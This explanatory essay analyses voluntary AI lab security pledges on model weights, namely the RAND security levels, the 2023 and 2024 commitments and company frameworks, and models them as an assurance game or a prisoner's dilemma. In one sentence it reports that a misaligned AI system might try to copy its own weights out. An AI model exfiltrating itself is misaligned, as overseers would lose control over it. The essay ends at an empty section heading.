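# Voluntary AI lab security pledges as an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma

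## What AI developers have promised about security

A voluntary security pledge is an AI developer's public promise to protect its models from theft, with little law to enforce it. Suppose that two competing developers, or labs, have both promised strong security. Neither can inspect the other's systems, and each must decide how much to spend. Strong security costs money and slows research, and a lab that spends less than it promised may go unnoticed for years. If each lab would keep its promise as long as it expected the other to do the same, the pledges have a fair chance of being kept. If each lab does better by breaking its promise whatever the other does, good intentions won't be enough, and the labs will need some other reason to comply.

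### What there is to steal

A modern chatbot's AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the model performs well. RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organisation, devoted its report *Securing AI Model Weights* to them because nearly everything expensive about a model goes into producing them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a finished model of that generation cost less than a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). Someone who steals the weights therefore avoids paying for the data, the research and nearly all of the computing. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the design of the network, but RAND thinks an attacker might infer it from the weights. The architecture is also harder to protect, because an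 engineer can memorise it. Weights run to terabytes, so security staff can watch for unusually large transfers.

Different thieves have different reasons to steal a model. A stolen copy is free of the controls a company can apply on its own servers, where it can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and cut people off. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that someone with a stolen copy could strip out the model's safeguards and wouldn't have a reputation or a business to lose. Governments may have more to gain. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect the value of the best models to come increasingly from research the models do inside the lab, including research on better AI, and they see strong incentives for states to take such models or to stop rivals from getting them. They also list the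 model itself as a possible thief, since a misaligned AI system might try to copy itself out.

The value of stealing a model depends on how much better it is than the models anyone can download for free. Bengio and colleagues report that the best downloadable models are less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. A fraudster can probably accept that gap, but a state in a race might pay a great deal to close it.

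RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and cited press reports about Meta and Mistral. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though intruders had got into Microsoft's email systems. The lack of documented thefts is less reassuring than it sounds, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public.

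### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than thirty experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. To give companies and governments a common scale, it then sorted attackers into five grades of capability and defined a security level for each. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One measure RAND lists |
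|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication for staff |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or opportunistic efforts | Weights stay on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and the company's own insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store |
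| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Outside production use, weights sit on a completely isolated network |

RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. From SL4 upward, the measures reduce productivity and convenience, unlike those at lower levels. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time, and thought a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

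Two labs could both promise SL4 in good faith and build quite different defenses. RAND describes its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and its experts agreed only about SL1 and SL2. On the higher levels, some held that the SL3 measures would already keep everyone out, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most.

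Later work has added detail to the scale without replacing it. The standard by Thiergart and colleagues, a preliminary draft of March 2026, comes from a nonprofit task force that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It proposes a network with no outside connections, containing sealed enclaves for the weights, each within a single facility. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though contributing didn't imply endorsement. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough for SL5. In July 2026 RAND also published a companion scale for research know-how, which can leak in a short conversation. That report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore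 and colleagues, 2026), counts 44 lines of attack and again proposes five levels.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on July 21, 2023. The September 2023 version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists eight commitments. The third is to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". Companies agreed to treat these weights as core intellectual property, to limit access to people whose jobs require it, and to run a robust programme for detecting insider threats. They also agreed to store and use the weights in "an appropriately secure environment".

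The insider programme only has to match the protection that the company already gives its most valuable trade secrets. A company that is careless with those secrets can therefore be careless with its model weights and still keep the promise.

The scope of the commitments is also unclear. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, quote the July wording, which covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Taken literally, this meant that a lab slightly behind the leader had promised nothing about its weights. The September wording covers models more powerful than the best one the company itself has made, which fixes that problem but leaves it unclear whether a model stays covered once it has become the company's best. A lab looking for a way out could use these narrow readings, though the text doesn't require them. The companies meant the commitments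 to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect, and Ee and O'Brien questioned how much force the commitments would have without new legislation.

The next round of pledges came at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, lists sixteen signers, among them Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China. The sentence on weights repeats the White House phrase word for word. The signers also made a new promise. Each would publish a safety framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that threshold, including through "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". If it could not keep a model below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy that model. The signers set their own thresholds, with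 input from governments where appropriate.

The signers also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. This exception is modest for most of the commitments, but it may exclude most of the detail about security, because a full account of a company's defences would help attackers. The signers said they would still share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments.

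### The companies' own frameworks

METR, the research group that first proposed frontier AI safety frameworks, counted twenty signers of the Seoul commitments and twelve published frameworks as of December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Eleven of the twelve cover the security of model weights.

The more useful promises specify the type of attacker they cover. Google DeepMind ties its thresholds for dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels (SLs): SL2 for models that would give real help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that automate it. Microsoft promises protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders once it rates a model high-risk, which is roughly RAND's SL3. xAI says its security can already stop "a motivated non-state actor".

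Other developers list security practices without saying which attackers those practices should stop. For models of "High" capability, OpenAI's framework requires threat modelling, layered defences, access management and three further categories of practice. Cohere and Amazon describe controls they already use. An outsider could confirm that every listed practice was in place and still not know which attackers could get through. For models at its most dangerous level, Meta promises protection against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", which allows it to omit a measure because of its cost.

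The same level number can mean different things on different security scales. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, has a four-level scale on which level 2 should make theft highly unlikely even by a state-sponsored group. On RAND's scale, protection against leading state groups begins only at SL4.

Anthropic's framework has changed the most since METR's comparison. The version METR quotes committed the company, for models above a certain threshold, to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", with independent checks and expert attackers hired to test the defences. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 8, keeps those protections as a minimum but separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly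 in line with SL4. Anthropic's own plan at that threshold is to do ambitious security research, log its internal development work comprehensively and take a few other measures. The company declines to commit to following the industry recommendations alone, apart from some clauses tied to what its competitors do, and it describes the goals in its new safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

Google DeepMind puts a similar condition on its SL4 entry, saying it "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". So two of the more specific frameworks stop making individual promises at about the point where the weights become most worth stealing.

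### Vague, unpunished and uninspected

Nearly all of these promises depend on words like "robust", "appropriate" and "rigorous", and where they name a RAND security level, experts disagree about what the upper levels require. None of the texts sets a penalty for falling short or gives competitors the right to inspect a developer's security. Anthropic plans to submit its risk reports to outside reviewers, which is more than most developers offer. All of the texts were written before the White House accord of September 2026.

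The law has begun to require developers to keep some of their promises. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to "implement" and "comply with" it, so a developer that ignores its own framework may be breaking the law. But developers still write their own frameworks, and a legal duty to comply gives them another reason to write ones that are easy to meet. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", but "adequate" is vague.

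Bengio and colleagues find that security varies across the industry, as one would expect with so much left to each company, and that it may not withstand sophisticated attackers. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. The companies' actual security may differ by more or less than their promises do. Bengio and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to hold off the best-resourced attackers. They think a coordinated effort could make some improvements fairly quickly, but securing facilities and the hardware supply chain would probably take years, and private companies lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have.

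Cost is the other obstacle. *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 research agenda, argues that private firms have a structural reason to underinvest in SL5, because each further layer of protection costs much more than the last and much of the benefit goes to society at large. It therefore calls for government money and shared infrastructure. Without them, each lab has to decide whether to pay the full cost of protection that also benefits others, without knowing what its rivals are doing.

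### Players, choices and payoffs

Game theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with decisions in which the best choice for one party may depend on what another does. A game has players, choices and payoffs. Here the players are two labs, A and B. Each can comply, which means paying for the security it promised, or cut corners, which means quietly spending less. The four possible outcomes are that both comply, both cut corners, only A complies, or only B complies. A payoff is a number that represents how much a lab values an outcome. It takes into account money, the speed of research, the chance of a theft and the damage it would do, the lab's standing with customers, and any concern its leaders have for the public.

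A lab's best reply is the choice it values most, given what its rival does. If B complies, and A would then value complying at 8 and cutting corners at 6, A's best reply is to comply. Now suppose the money saved by cutting corners would let A release its next model a month earlier, which raises the 6 to a 9. A's best reply is then to cut corners, although nothing about B has changed. A's best reply if B cuts corners depends on a separate pair of numbers and may well differ.

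An equilibrium is a pair of choices, one for each lab, in which neither lab would gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual compliance is therefore an equilibrium if neither A nor B would gain by cutting corners while the other complies. Each lab's compliance is then a best reply to the other's, and the pledges can last without anyone enforcing them. If either lab would gain, it has a reason to break its word even while the other keeps its own.

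Two labs can be stuck in an equilibrium that both dislike, because neither can do better by changing only its own choice. A game can also have several equilibria, and which one the labs reach may then depend on what they expect of each other.

There are more than two real labs, and they choose among many degrees of security. The two-by-two game leaves this out to make the temptation to defect easy to see. In this game, which of the four pairs of choices are equilibria depends only on how each lab ranks the four outcomes.

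## The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game told apart

Each lab ranks four possible outcomes by their payoffs. Its payoff is R when both labs comply, T when it alone cuts corners, P when both cut corners, and S when it alone complies. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the letters stand for reward, temptation, punishment and sucker.

### The prisoner's dilemma

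A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Each lab would most like to cut corners while the other complies (T), then for both to comply (R), then for both to cut corners (P), and would least like to comply while the other cuts corners (S). In this example T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B complies | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
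| A cuts corners | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 5 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 0 by complying and 1 by cutting corners. A does better by cutting corners in both cases, so game theorists say that cutting corners strictly dominates complying. B faces the same payoffs, so B cuts corners too.

Mutual compliance isn't an equilibrium, because either lab could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by cutting corners. If only one lab complies, it could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by cutting corners too. Mutual corner-cutting is the only equilibrium, and it leaves each lab with 1 when both could have had 3. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs.

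In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of RAND had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row to see whether real people would settle on the equilibrium. The mathematician Albert Tucker later made up the story of two prisoners, each better off confessing whatever the other does, to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) reports six experiments and analyses of how well game theory fits actual behaviour.

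### The assurance game

In an assurance game, R > T ≥ P > S. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, each lab prefers mutual compliance (R) to cutting corners alone (T), and T and P may tie. The rest of the order is the same. Here R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0.

| | B complies | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A cuts corners | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B complies, A gets 4 by complying and 3 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 0 by complying and 2 by cutting corners. A's best reply is therefore to do whatever B does. This gives two equilibria, one in which both labs comply and one in which both cut corners. When the labs choose differently, either lab would gain by switching.

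The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality*. Early hunters could take a deer only if each kept to his post, but a man who saw a hare within reach would chase it and care little that his companions lost the deer. Rousseau blames this on a lack of foresight and doesn't say how the hunters valued the two animals. Jervis ranked the outcomes in full in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), where everyone prefers a share of the stag and leaves his post only for fear that someone else will. He was writing about states and disarmament, and compared the game with the prisoner's dilemma. The name "assurance game" goes back to Sen's *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967). The philosopher Brian Skyrms later argued that the game deserved far more attention than it had received. In *The Stag Hunt*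 (2001), he finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where rowing is worth the effort only if the other man rows too.

### A test for telling them apart

The two games differ in whether a lab would still cut corners if it were certain that its rival complied. The lab would then only need to compare R, its payoff when both comply, with T, its payoff when it alone cuts corners. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would cut corners because T is 5 and R is 3. In the assurance game, it would comply because R is 4 and T is 3. This test works only if the lab treats its rival's compliance as fixed. If a lab complies because it fears retaliation next year, its choice reflects the incentives of repeated play rather than these single-round payoffs.

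People listing their options can easily leave out the comparison that distinguishes the two games. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, on the Persian-Afghan border. It considered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did. The memorandum argued for building because Britain would be much worse off if Russia built alone, whereas if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. Without that outcome there is no R, so nobody can tell from the memorandum which game Britain thought it was playing. A lab that considers only what happens if its rivals cut corners likewise leaves out the outcome in which no lab does.

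The test also has to cover each lab separately, since two rivals may rank the outcomes differently. Suppose lab A has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and lab B has those of an assurance game. A cuts corners whatever B does. B would comply if it expected A to comply, but if it knows A's payoffs, it expects A to cut corners and does best by cutting corners too. Mutual corner-cutting is therefore the only equilibrium, and A's payoffs alone are enough to leave both labs worse off than if both had complied.

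### Why the outcome doesn't reveal the game

Suppose an investigation after a theft finds that two labs had both underspent on security for years. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab gave in to the temptation to underspend and would have done so even if its rival had kept its pledge. In an assurance game, each may have wanted to comply but held back because it didn't trust the other to do the same. The investigators would find the same budgets and missing controls in both cases.

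According to Jervis, players in the prisoner's dilemma have both offensive and defensive reasons to defect, while players in the assurance game, or stag hunt, have only defensive ones. A hunter might doubt that the others understand the situation or can control themselves, or might suspect that they doubt someone else. Voicing such doubts can make matters worse, because a hunter who hears that others distrust him expects them to leave the hunt and so has more reason to leave first. Even partners who trust each other today may worry about the future, since leaders can't bind their successors. Jervis was writing about governments, but this worry also applies to AI companies, because their leaders change too.

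### Two neighbouring games

A lab that would cut corners against a compliant rival could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or a game of Chicken, in which T > R > S > P. The games differ in what the lab would do if it were certain that its rival was cutting corners. It would cut corners too in a prisoner's dilemma, but in Chicken it would comply, because the worst outcome is the one where neither lab complies. Rapoport and Guyer classified two-by-two games by such payoff orders in 1966, in work that Oye (1985) calls definitive in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*.

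| Game | Best reply if the rival complies | Best reply if the rival cuts corners | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cut corners | Cut corners | Both cut corners |
| Assurance game | Comply | Cut corners | Both comply, or both cut corners |
| Chicken | Cut corners | Comply | One complies and the other cuts corners |
| Complying always pays | Comply | Comply | Both comply |

Two labs that rent space in the same data centre might play Chicken over its alarm system. One good system protects both, so each lab would like the other to pay for it, but would rather pay alone than go without one. Chicken fits less well when each lab keeps its weights on its own premises, because one lab's alarm doesn't protect the other's building.

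In the last row of the table, a lab complies for its own sake, so a pledge adds little. Multifactor authentication for staff probably fits this row for most companies, because it is cheap and stops common attacks whatever competitors do. The isolated networks of SL5 are expensive, and a lab may not build them for its own sake. The same two labs could therefore be playing one game over basic measures and another over expensive ones, so a claim about which game labs are in should specify the level of security it covers.

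### How much trust compliance needs

In the assurance game, A has to choose before it knows what B will do. Let b be the probability A assigns to B complying. With the numbers above, A's expected payoff from complying is bR + (1 − b)S = 4b, and its expected payoff from cutting corners is bT + (1 − b)P = 3b + 2(1 − b) = 2 + b. Complying is at least as good when 4b ≥ 2 + b, which means b ≥ 2/3.

The general formula comes from the same comparison. Complying pays when

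b(R − T) ≥ (1 − b)(P − S).

R − T is what A gains by complying if B turns out to comply, and P − S is what A loses by complying if B turns out to cut corners. Solving for b gives the belief threshold:

b* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)) = 2 / (1 + 2) = 2/3.

No such threshold exists in the prisoner's dilemma. Complying is worth 3b to A and cutting corners is worth 1 + 4b, which is larger for every possible b. A therefore still cuts corners even if it becomes more confident that its rival will comply.

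The threshold depends on the sizes of the payoffs, not just their order. Jervis lists changes that make cooperation more likely, and four of them follow directly from the formula: a larger reward for mutual cooperation (R), a smaller loss from being exploited (S), a smaller gain from exploiting the other side (T), and a worse result when nobody cooperates (P). In the example, changing any one of these payoffs by one point in the helpful direction lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. The remaining item, anything that makes each side expect the other to cooperate, raises b itself.

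Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited matters most. A hunter who will starve if he misses today's meal may chase the rabbit even though he prefers venison and trusts his companions. If S in the example fell from 0 to −6, the threshold would rise to 8/9. A small lab that could go bankrupt if it paid for security and its rivals didn't may therefore need much more assurance than a rich one, even if both rank the outcomes the same way.

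### Why the safer choice can win

If A has no idea what B will do and treats B's two choices as equally likely, complying is worth 2 to A and cutting corners is worth 2.5, so A cuts corners. In a symmetric game like this one, an equilibrium in which both players make the same choice is risk dominant if that choice is the best reply to a fifty-fifty guess. Cutting corners is risk dominant whenever b* is above 1/2, or equivalently whenever P − S is greater than R − T. Here P − S is 2, which is what A loses by complying when B cuts corners, and R − T is 1, which is what A loses by cutting corners when B complies.

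Both labs prefer the equilibrium in which both comply, which gives each of them 4 rather than 2. But a lab that cuts corners is sure of at least 2, whereas a lab that complies may get nothing. Skyrms gives a starker example in which a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a shared stag is worth 4, and hunting stag alone is worth 0. Hunting stag then has the higher expected payoff only if the probability that the other hunter does the same is above 3/4. Skyrms concludes that rational players can hunt stag together, but "need a measure of trust to do so".

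Mistrust doesn't necessarily wear off with experience, either. Skyrms describes models of large populations in which players drift towards whatever has been paying best and occasionally switch at random. If the random switches are rare, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare. Arranging the players in a circle, so that each deals only with neighbours, just gets them to hunting hare faster. Stag hunting does better if one central player deals with everyone and changes strategy less often than the others. When that player switches to stag, the rest usually follow within two rounds, and in the long run the group hunts stag about half the time. Stag hunting does better still if players can choose their partners, because stag hunters then find each other and do well. Frontier labs are few and make deliberate choices, so these results don't forecast what they will do, but the results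 do show that a better equilibrium can exist for a long time without anybody reaching it.

### Six labs and one weak link

With more labs, each has more rivals to trust. *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) defines a stag hunt for any number of players in which the safe choice pays a fixed amount and the risky choice pays more as more players make it. A harsher case, in which a single cheat spoils the result, is easier to calculate. In a six-lab example, a complying lab gets 4 if all five rivals comply and 0 otherwise. A lab that cuts corners gets 3 if all five rivals comply and 2 otherwise.

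Each lab compares the same payoffs as before, but b is now the probability that all five rivals comply, and it must reach 2/3. If the rivals choose independently and each complies with probability q, that probability is q⁵. The lab must therefore believe each rival is about 92% likely to comply. At 90%, the chance that all five comply is only 59%, which is below 2/3.

Independence is a strong assumption. Labs hire from the same pool of engineers, buy from some of the same suppliers and face the same pressure to release new models, so they may well keep or break their promises together. If they always did so, 67% trust in each rival would be enough, because whatever one rival did, the others would do too. In the least favourable case, where failures never coincide, the requirement is about 93%. Relaxing the one-cheat rule so that the labs could tolerate one cheat among the five rivals would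 lower the requirement under independence to about 77%.

Hume made a similar point about draining a meadow. Two neighbours can agree to do it, because each easily knows the other's mind and sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people could hardly manage it. Skyrms attributes the difficulty to the problem of trust, which grows with every person whose help is essential. With the payoffs used here, each of the other 999 neighbours would have to be about 99.96% reliable.

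### Changing the label by changing the payoffs

Writers on AI disagree about which game describes the race to build more powerful systems. Abraham, Kavner and Moon call it a prisoner's dilemma in the title of their RAND report, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is a "trust dilemma" because winning would be so dangerous. Babic and Wong (2026) prefer the stag hunt because they think countries gain more by cooperating on AI. These writers disagree mostly about the payoffs, and the algebra in a forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, shows how the label changes with them.

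In the post's model, two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence or hold off. Let W be the gain from winning with an AI that stays under control, p the chance that the winner loses control of it, and D the size of the resulting loss to everyone. Losing the race to a controlled AI costs W. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, so the expected gain and loss from the race itself cancel out. Holding off counts as complying, which gives these payoffs:

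- R = 0, if neither builds
- T = (1 − p)W − pD, for the only builder
- P = −pD, if both build
- S = −(1 − p)W − pD, for the side that holds off alone

For any p between 0 and 1, T > P > S and R > P. Whether T is also greater than R, which is zero, depends on p. The game is a prisoner's dilemma while p is below W/(W + D), because T is then above zero. Once p exceeds that threshold, T falls below zero and the game becomes an assurance game. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the switch comes at p = 10%. The post replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who thinks mutual restraint would require a chance of doom "well north of 50%". In this model, the switch comes as late as 50% only if doom is no worse than victory is good.

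The post's algebra is right, but reclassifying the game as an assurance game means less than it seems to. With the post's payoffs, the belief threshold is b* = (1 − p)W/(pD). When D is nine times W and p is 11%, the game is an assurance game, yet each side must be about 90% sure that the other will hold off. At p = 20%, the threshold drops to 44%. An agreement is therefore an equilibrium just past the point where the game becomes an assurance game, but only very trusting rivals would reach it. The post does acknowledge that verification and assurance are the hard part.

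Ash also fears what happens if the other side builds in secret and wins. The post is right that the harm from losing, however great, never turns an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, but greater harm does raise the threshold. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would rise from 44% to about 62%.

It also matters whose estimates go into the model. The post cites AI company leaders who take the danger seriously, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who have both put the probability of doom at 10% or more. But the game depends on how bad they think doom is relative to how good winning is, as well as on the probability. Someone who says 10% is in an assurance game only if they think doom is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. A rival who says 5% and thinks doom is nine times as bad is still in a prisoner's dilemma, and one tempted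 side is enough to bring about the race.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate models of the international conflicts that scholars use them to explain, and that better models are needed for the enforcement of agreements without a central authority. For security pledges, the more immediate difficulty is that the post's result depends on a disaster hitting the builder as hard as everyone else, which is why a larger p lowers T so quickly. A lab that skimps on security also lowers its own T by putting its weights at risk. But if most of the harm from a theft falls on other labs or the public, T may stay above R however dangerous the theft would be.

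## How costs and spillovers decide which game is played

A model can include the price of security, how much of the harm from a theft falls on the careless lab, and the damage that one lab's carelessness does to another. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, built a model of this kind for airlines deciding whether to pay for baggage screening. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags still takes on bags from other airlines, which it has no time to inspect. In December 1988 a bomb in a bag checked in at Malta travelled through Frankfurt to London, where it went aboard Pan Am flight 103. Nobody inspected the bag at Frankfurt or London. Kunreuther and Heal apply the same reasoning to fire protection and computer networks. With two AI labs in place of two airlines, the model produces either the assurance game or the prisoner's dilemma, depending on a few numbers.

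### One model, four regions

Each lab has an income Y and decides whether to pay c for the security it promised. If it doesn't pay, its own weaknesses cause it a loss L with probability p. Paying c removes this risk. An unsecured rival can also cause the lab to lose L, with probability q, and the lab's own security doesn't protect against this. A lab can lose L only once, so a rival can't add to a loss that the lab's own weaknesses have already caused.

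The payoffs are:

- R = Y − c, if both labs comply
- T = Y − pL, for a lab that alone cuts corners
- S = Y − c − qL, for a lab that alone complies
- P = Y − pL − (1 − p)qL, if both cut corners

If the rival complies, complying is better when R > T, or c < pL, meaning that security costs less than the expected loss it prevents. If the rival cuts corners, complying is better when S > P, which simplifies to c < pL(1 − q). Security is worth less here because the rival's carelessness causes the loss anyway with probability q. Both labs prefer mutual compliance to mutual corner-cutting when R > P, or c < pL + (1 − p)qL.

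These comparisons divide the possible costs into four regions. The middle column uses L = 100, p = 0.2 and q = 0.5.

| Cost of security | In the example | Game |
|---|---|---|
| c < pL(1 − q) | Below 10 | Complying always pays |
| pL(1 − q) < c < pL | 10 to 20 | Assurance game |
| pL < c < pL + (1 − p)qL | 20 to 60 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c > pL + (1 − p)qL | Above 60 | Neither lab wants security, even if both would have it |

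With an income of 100 and a security cost of 15, the payoffs are:

| | B complies | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 85, 85 | 35, 80 |
| A cuts corners | 80, 35 | 40, 40 |

A's best reply is to do whatever B does, so this is an assurance game. With a cost of 30, the payoffs become:

| | B complies | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 70, 70 | 20, 80 |
| A cuts corners | 80, 20 | 40, 40 |

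Now A does better by cutting corners whatever B does, although each lab would get 70 if neither cut corners and only 40 if both did. The thieves and the losses are the same in both tables, so doubling the price of security was enough to turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

The cost of security also matters inside the assurance region. With these payoffs, the belief threshold is b* = (c − pL(1 − q)) / (pqL). A lab that pays 11 for security needs to believe its rival is at least 10% likely to comply. This threshold rises to 50% at a cost of 15 and 90% at a cost of 19.

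The assurance region exists only because a lab can't lose L twice. If a second loss hurt as much as the first, security would be worth pL whatever the rival did, and there would be no assurance region between the one where complying is always better and the prisoner's dilemma. Whether a lab can lose L twice depends on the kind of loss. It may be able to lose its technical lead only once, since a leak of a rival's equally good model might destroy that lead. Lawsuits and angry customers are different, because a lab whose own model is stolen will face them in addition to any losses from its rival's leak.

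### What the numbers stand for in a lab

The cost c is what a lab spends on the promised security beyond what it would have spent anyway. It includes staff, hardware, buildings and research time. Research time is harder to price, but a lab can still estimate c from its own budgets.

L is the future revenue and the lead that a lab loses when its model is stolen. It excludes the cost of training the model, because the lab still has the model after a theft. The size of the loss depends on the thief. It may be very small if a gang uses the model for fraud, but could be large if a competitor sells a cheap copy. Harm to the public counts toward L only if the lab's leaders care about it or somebody makes the lab pay for it, so the public may badly want security that neither lab wants.

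Nobody outside the labs has a good estimate of p, and the labs may not have one either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed theft of weights, so there is no public record from which to calculate a rate. The spillover probability q is even harder to estimate because it depends on how a theft from one lab would affect another.

The example's value for q is also on the high side. For airlines, q can be larger than p, because a careless airline may pass on more bombs than explode on its own planes. For labs, break-ins at a careless lab would have to hurt its rival more often than the lab itself. That could happen if intruders used one lab's access to a shared supplier to reach the other's weights. But if the rival is harmed only when the careless lab's model is stolen, q can't exceed p, a limit that Kunreuther and Heal also apply to computer networks. Suppose thieves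 rob an unsecured lab with probability 0.2, and half of these thefts also cost its rival 100. Then q is 0.1, and the boundaries move from 10, 20 and 60 to 18, 20 and 28. Kunreuther and Heal use the same values of p and q in their example.

The assurance region is now only 2 points wide, and it shrinks quickly as thefts become rarer. If p were 0.02 and half of thefts still spilled over, the assurance region would run from 1.98 to 2 and the prisoner's dilemma from 2 to 2.98. So for two labs facing a small risk of theft, this kind of interdependence does little to create an assurance game. Something else would have to create it, such as leaders who dislike breaking promises.

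The model's assumption that complying gives perfect security is also generous, particularly at the upper RAND levels. If complying only halves both the chance of a direct loss and the spillover, and the other original numbers stay the same, complying is always the better choice when it costs less than 5. Costs from 5 to 7.5 produce an assurance game, and costs from 7.5 to 27.5 produce a prisoner's dilemma. A lab with a cost of 15 would therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma instead of the assurance game it faced under perfect security.

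### More labs, and unequal ones

Adding labs widens the assurance region. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) distinguishes harm that can strike only one victim, such as a bomb that destroys one plane, from harm that can strike many, such as a virus that infects every computer on a network. A stolen model is more like the virus, because the thief can copy it and use it against every competitor. With six labs, p = 0.2 and q = 0.1 for each careless rival, the chance that at least one of five careless rivals causes the loss is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A lab then benefits from complying regardless of what its rivals do only if security costs less than about 12, compared with 18 for two labs, while the upper limit of the assurance region stays at 20. As the number of careless rivals grows without limit, the amount worth paying for security falls to zero.

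If all the labs are identical, then in equilibrium either all comply or all cut corners. If their costs differ, some may comply while others cut corners. With the original numbers, a lab whose security costs 8 will comply whatever other labs do, and one whose security costs 25 will cut corners whatever other labs do, so the second lab's poor security keeps harming the first.

One lab's decision can also change what the others do. In Heal and Kunreuther's example of three airlines, one is especially dangerous to the other two. Security costs each of those two 85, but it is worth at most about 71 to them while the dangerous airline goes without it. Once the dangerous airline invests, security is worth more than 85 to them, so they invest too. If a careless firm is equally likely to harm any of the others, the firms to persuade first are those whose carelessness does the most harm. Among AI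 labs, that is probably the one with the most capable model.

A government could move labs from one region to another by changing their payoffs. A fine for cutting corners changes a lab's best replies in the same way as an equal reduction in the cost of security. At a cost of 30, a fine between 10 and 20 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and a fine above 20 makes complying the better choice whatever the rival does. Kunreuther and Heal also consider making each firm liable for the losses it causes others. In the example, a liable lab would pay up to (p + q)L, or 70, for security. But someone would have to prove where the harm came from, and after the Pan Am bombing, experts took many months to identify the bag that held the bomb.

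### RAND's race between countries

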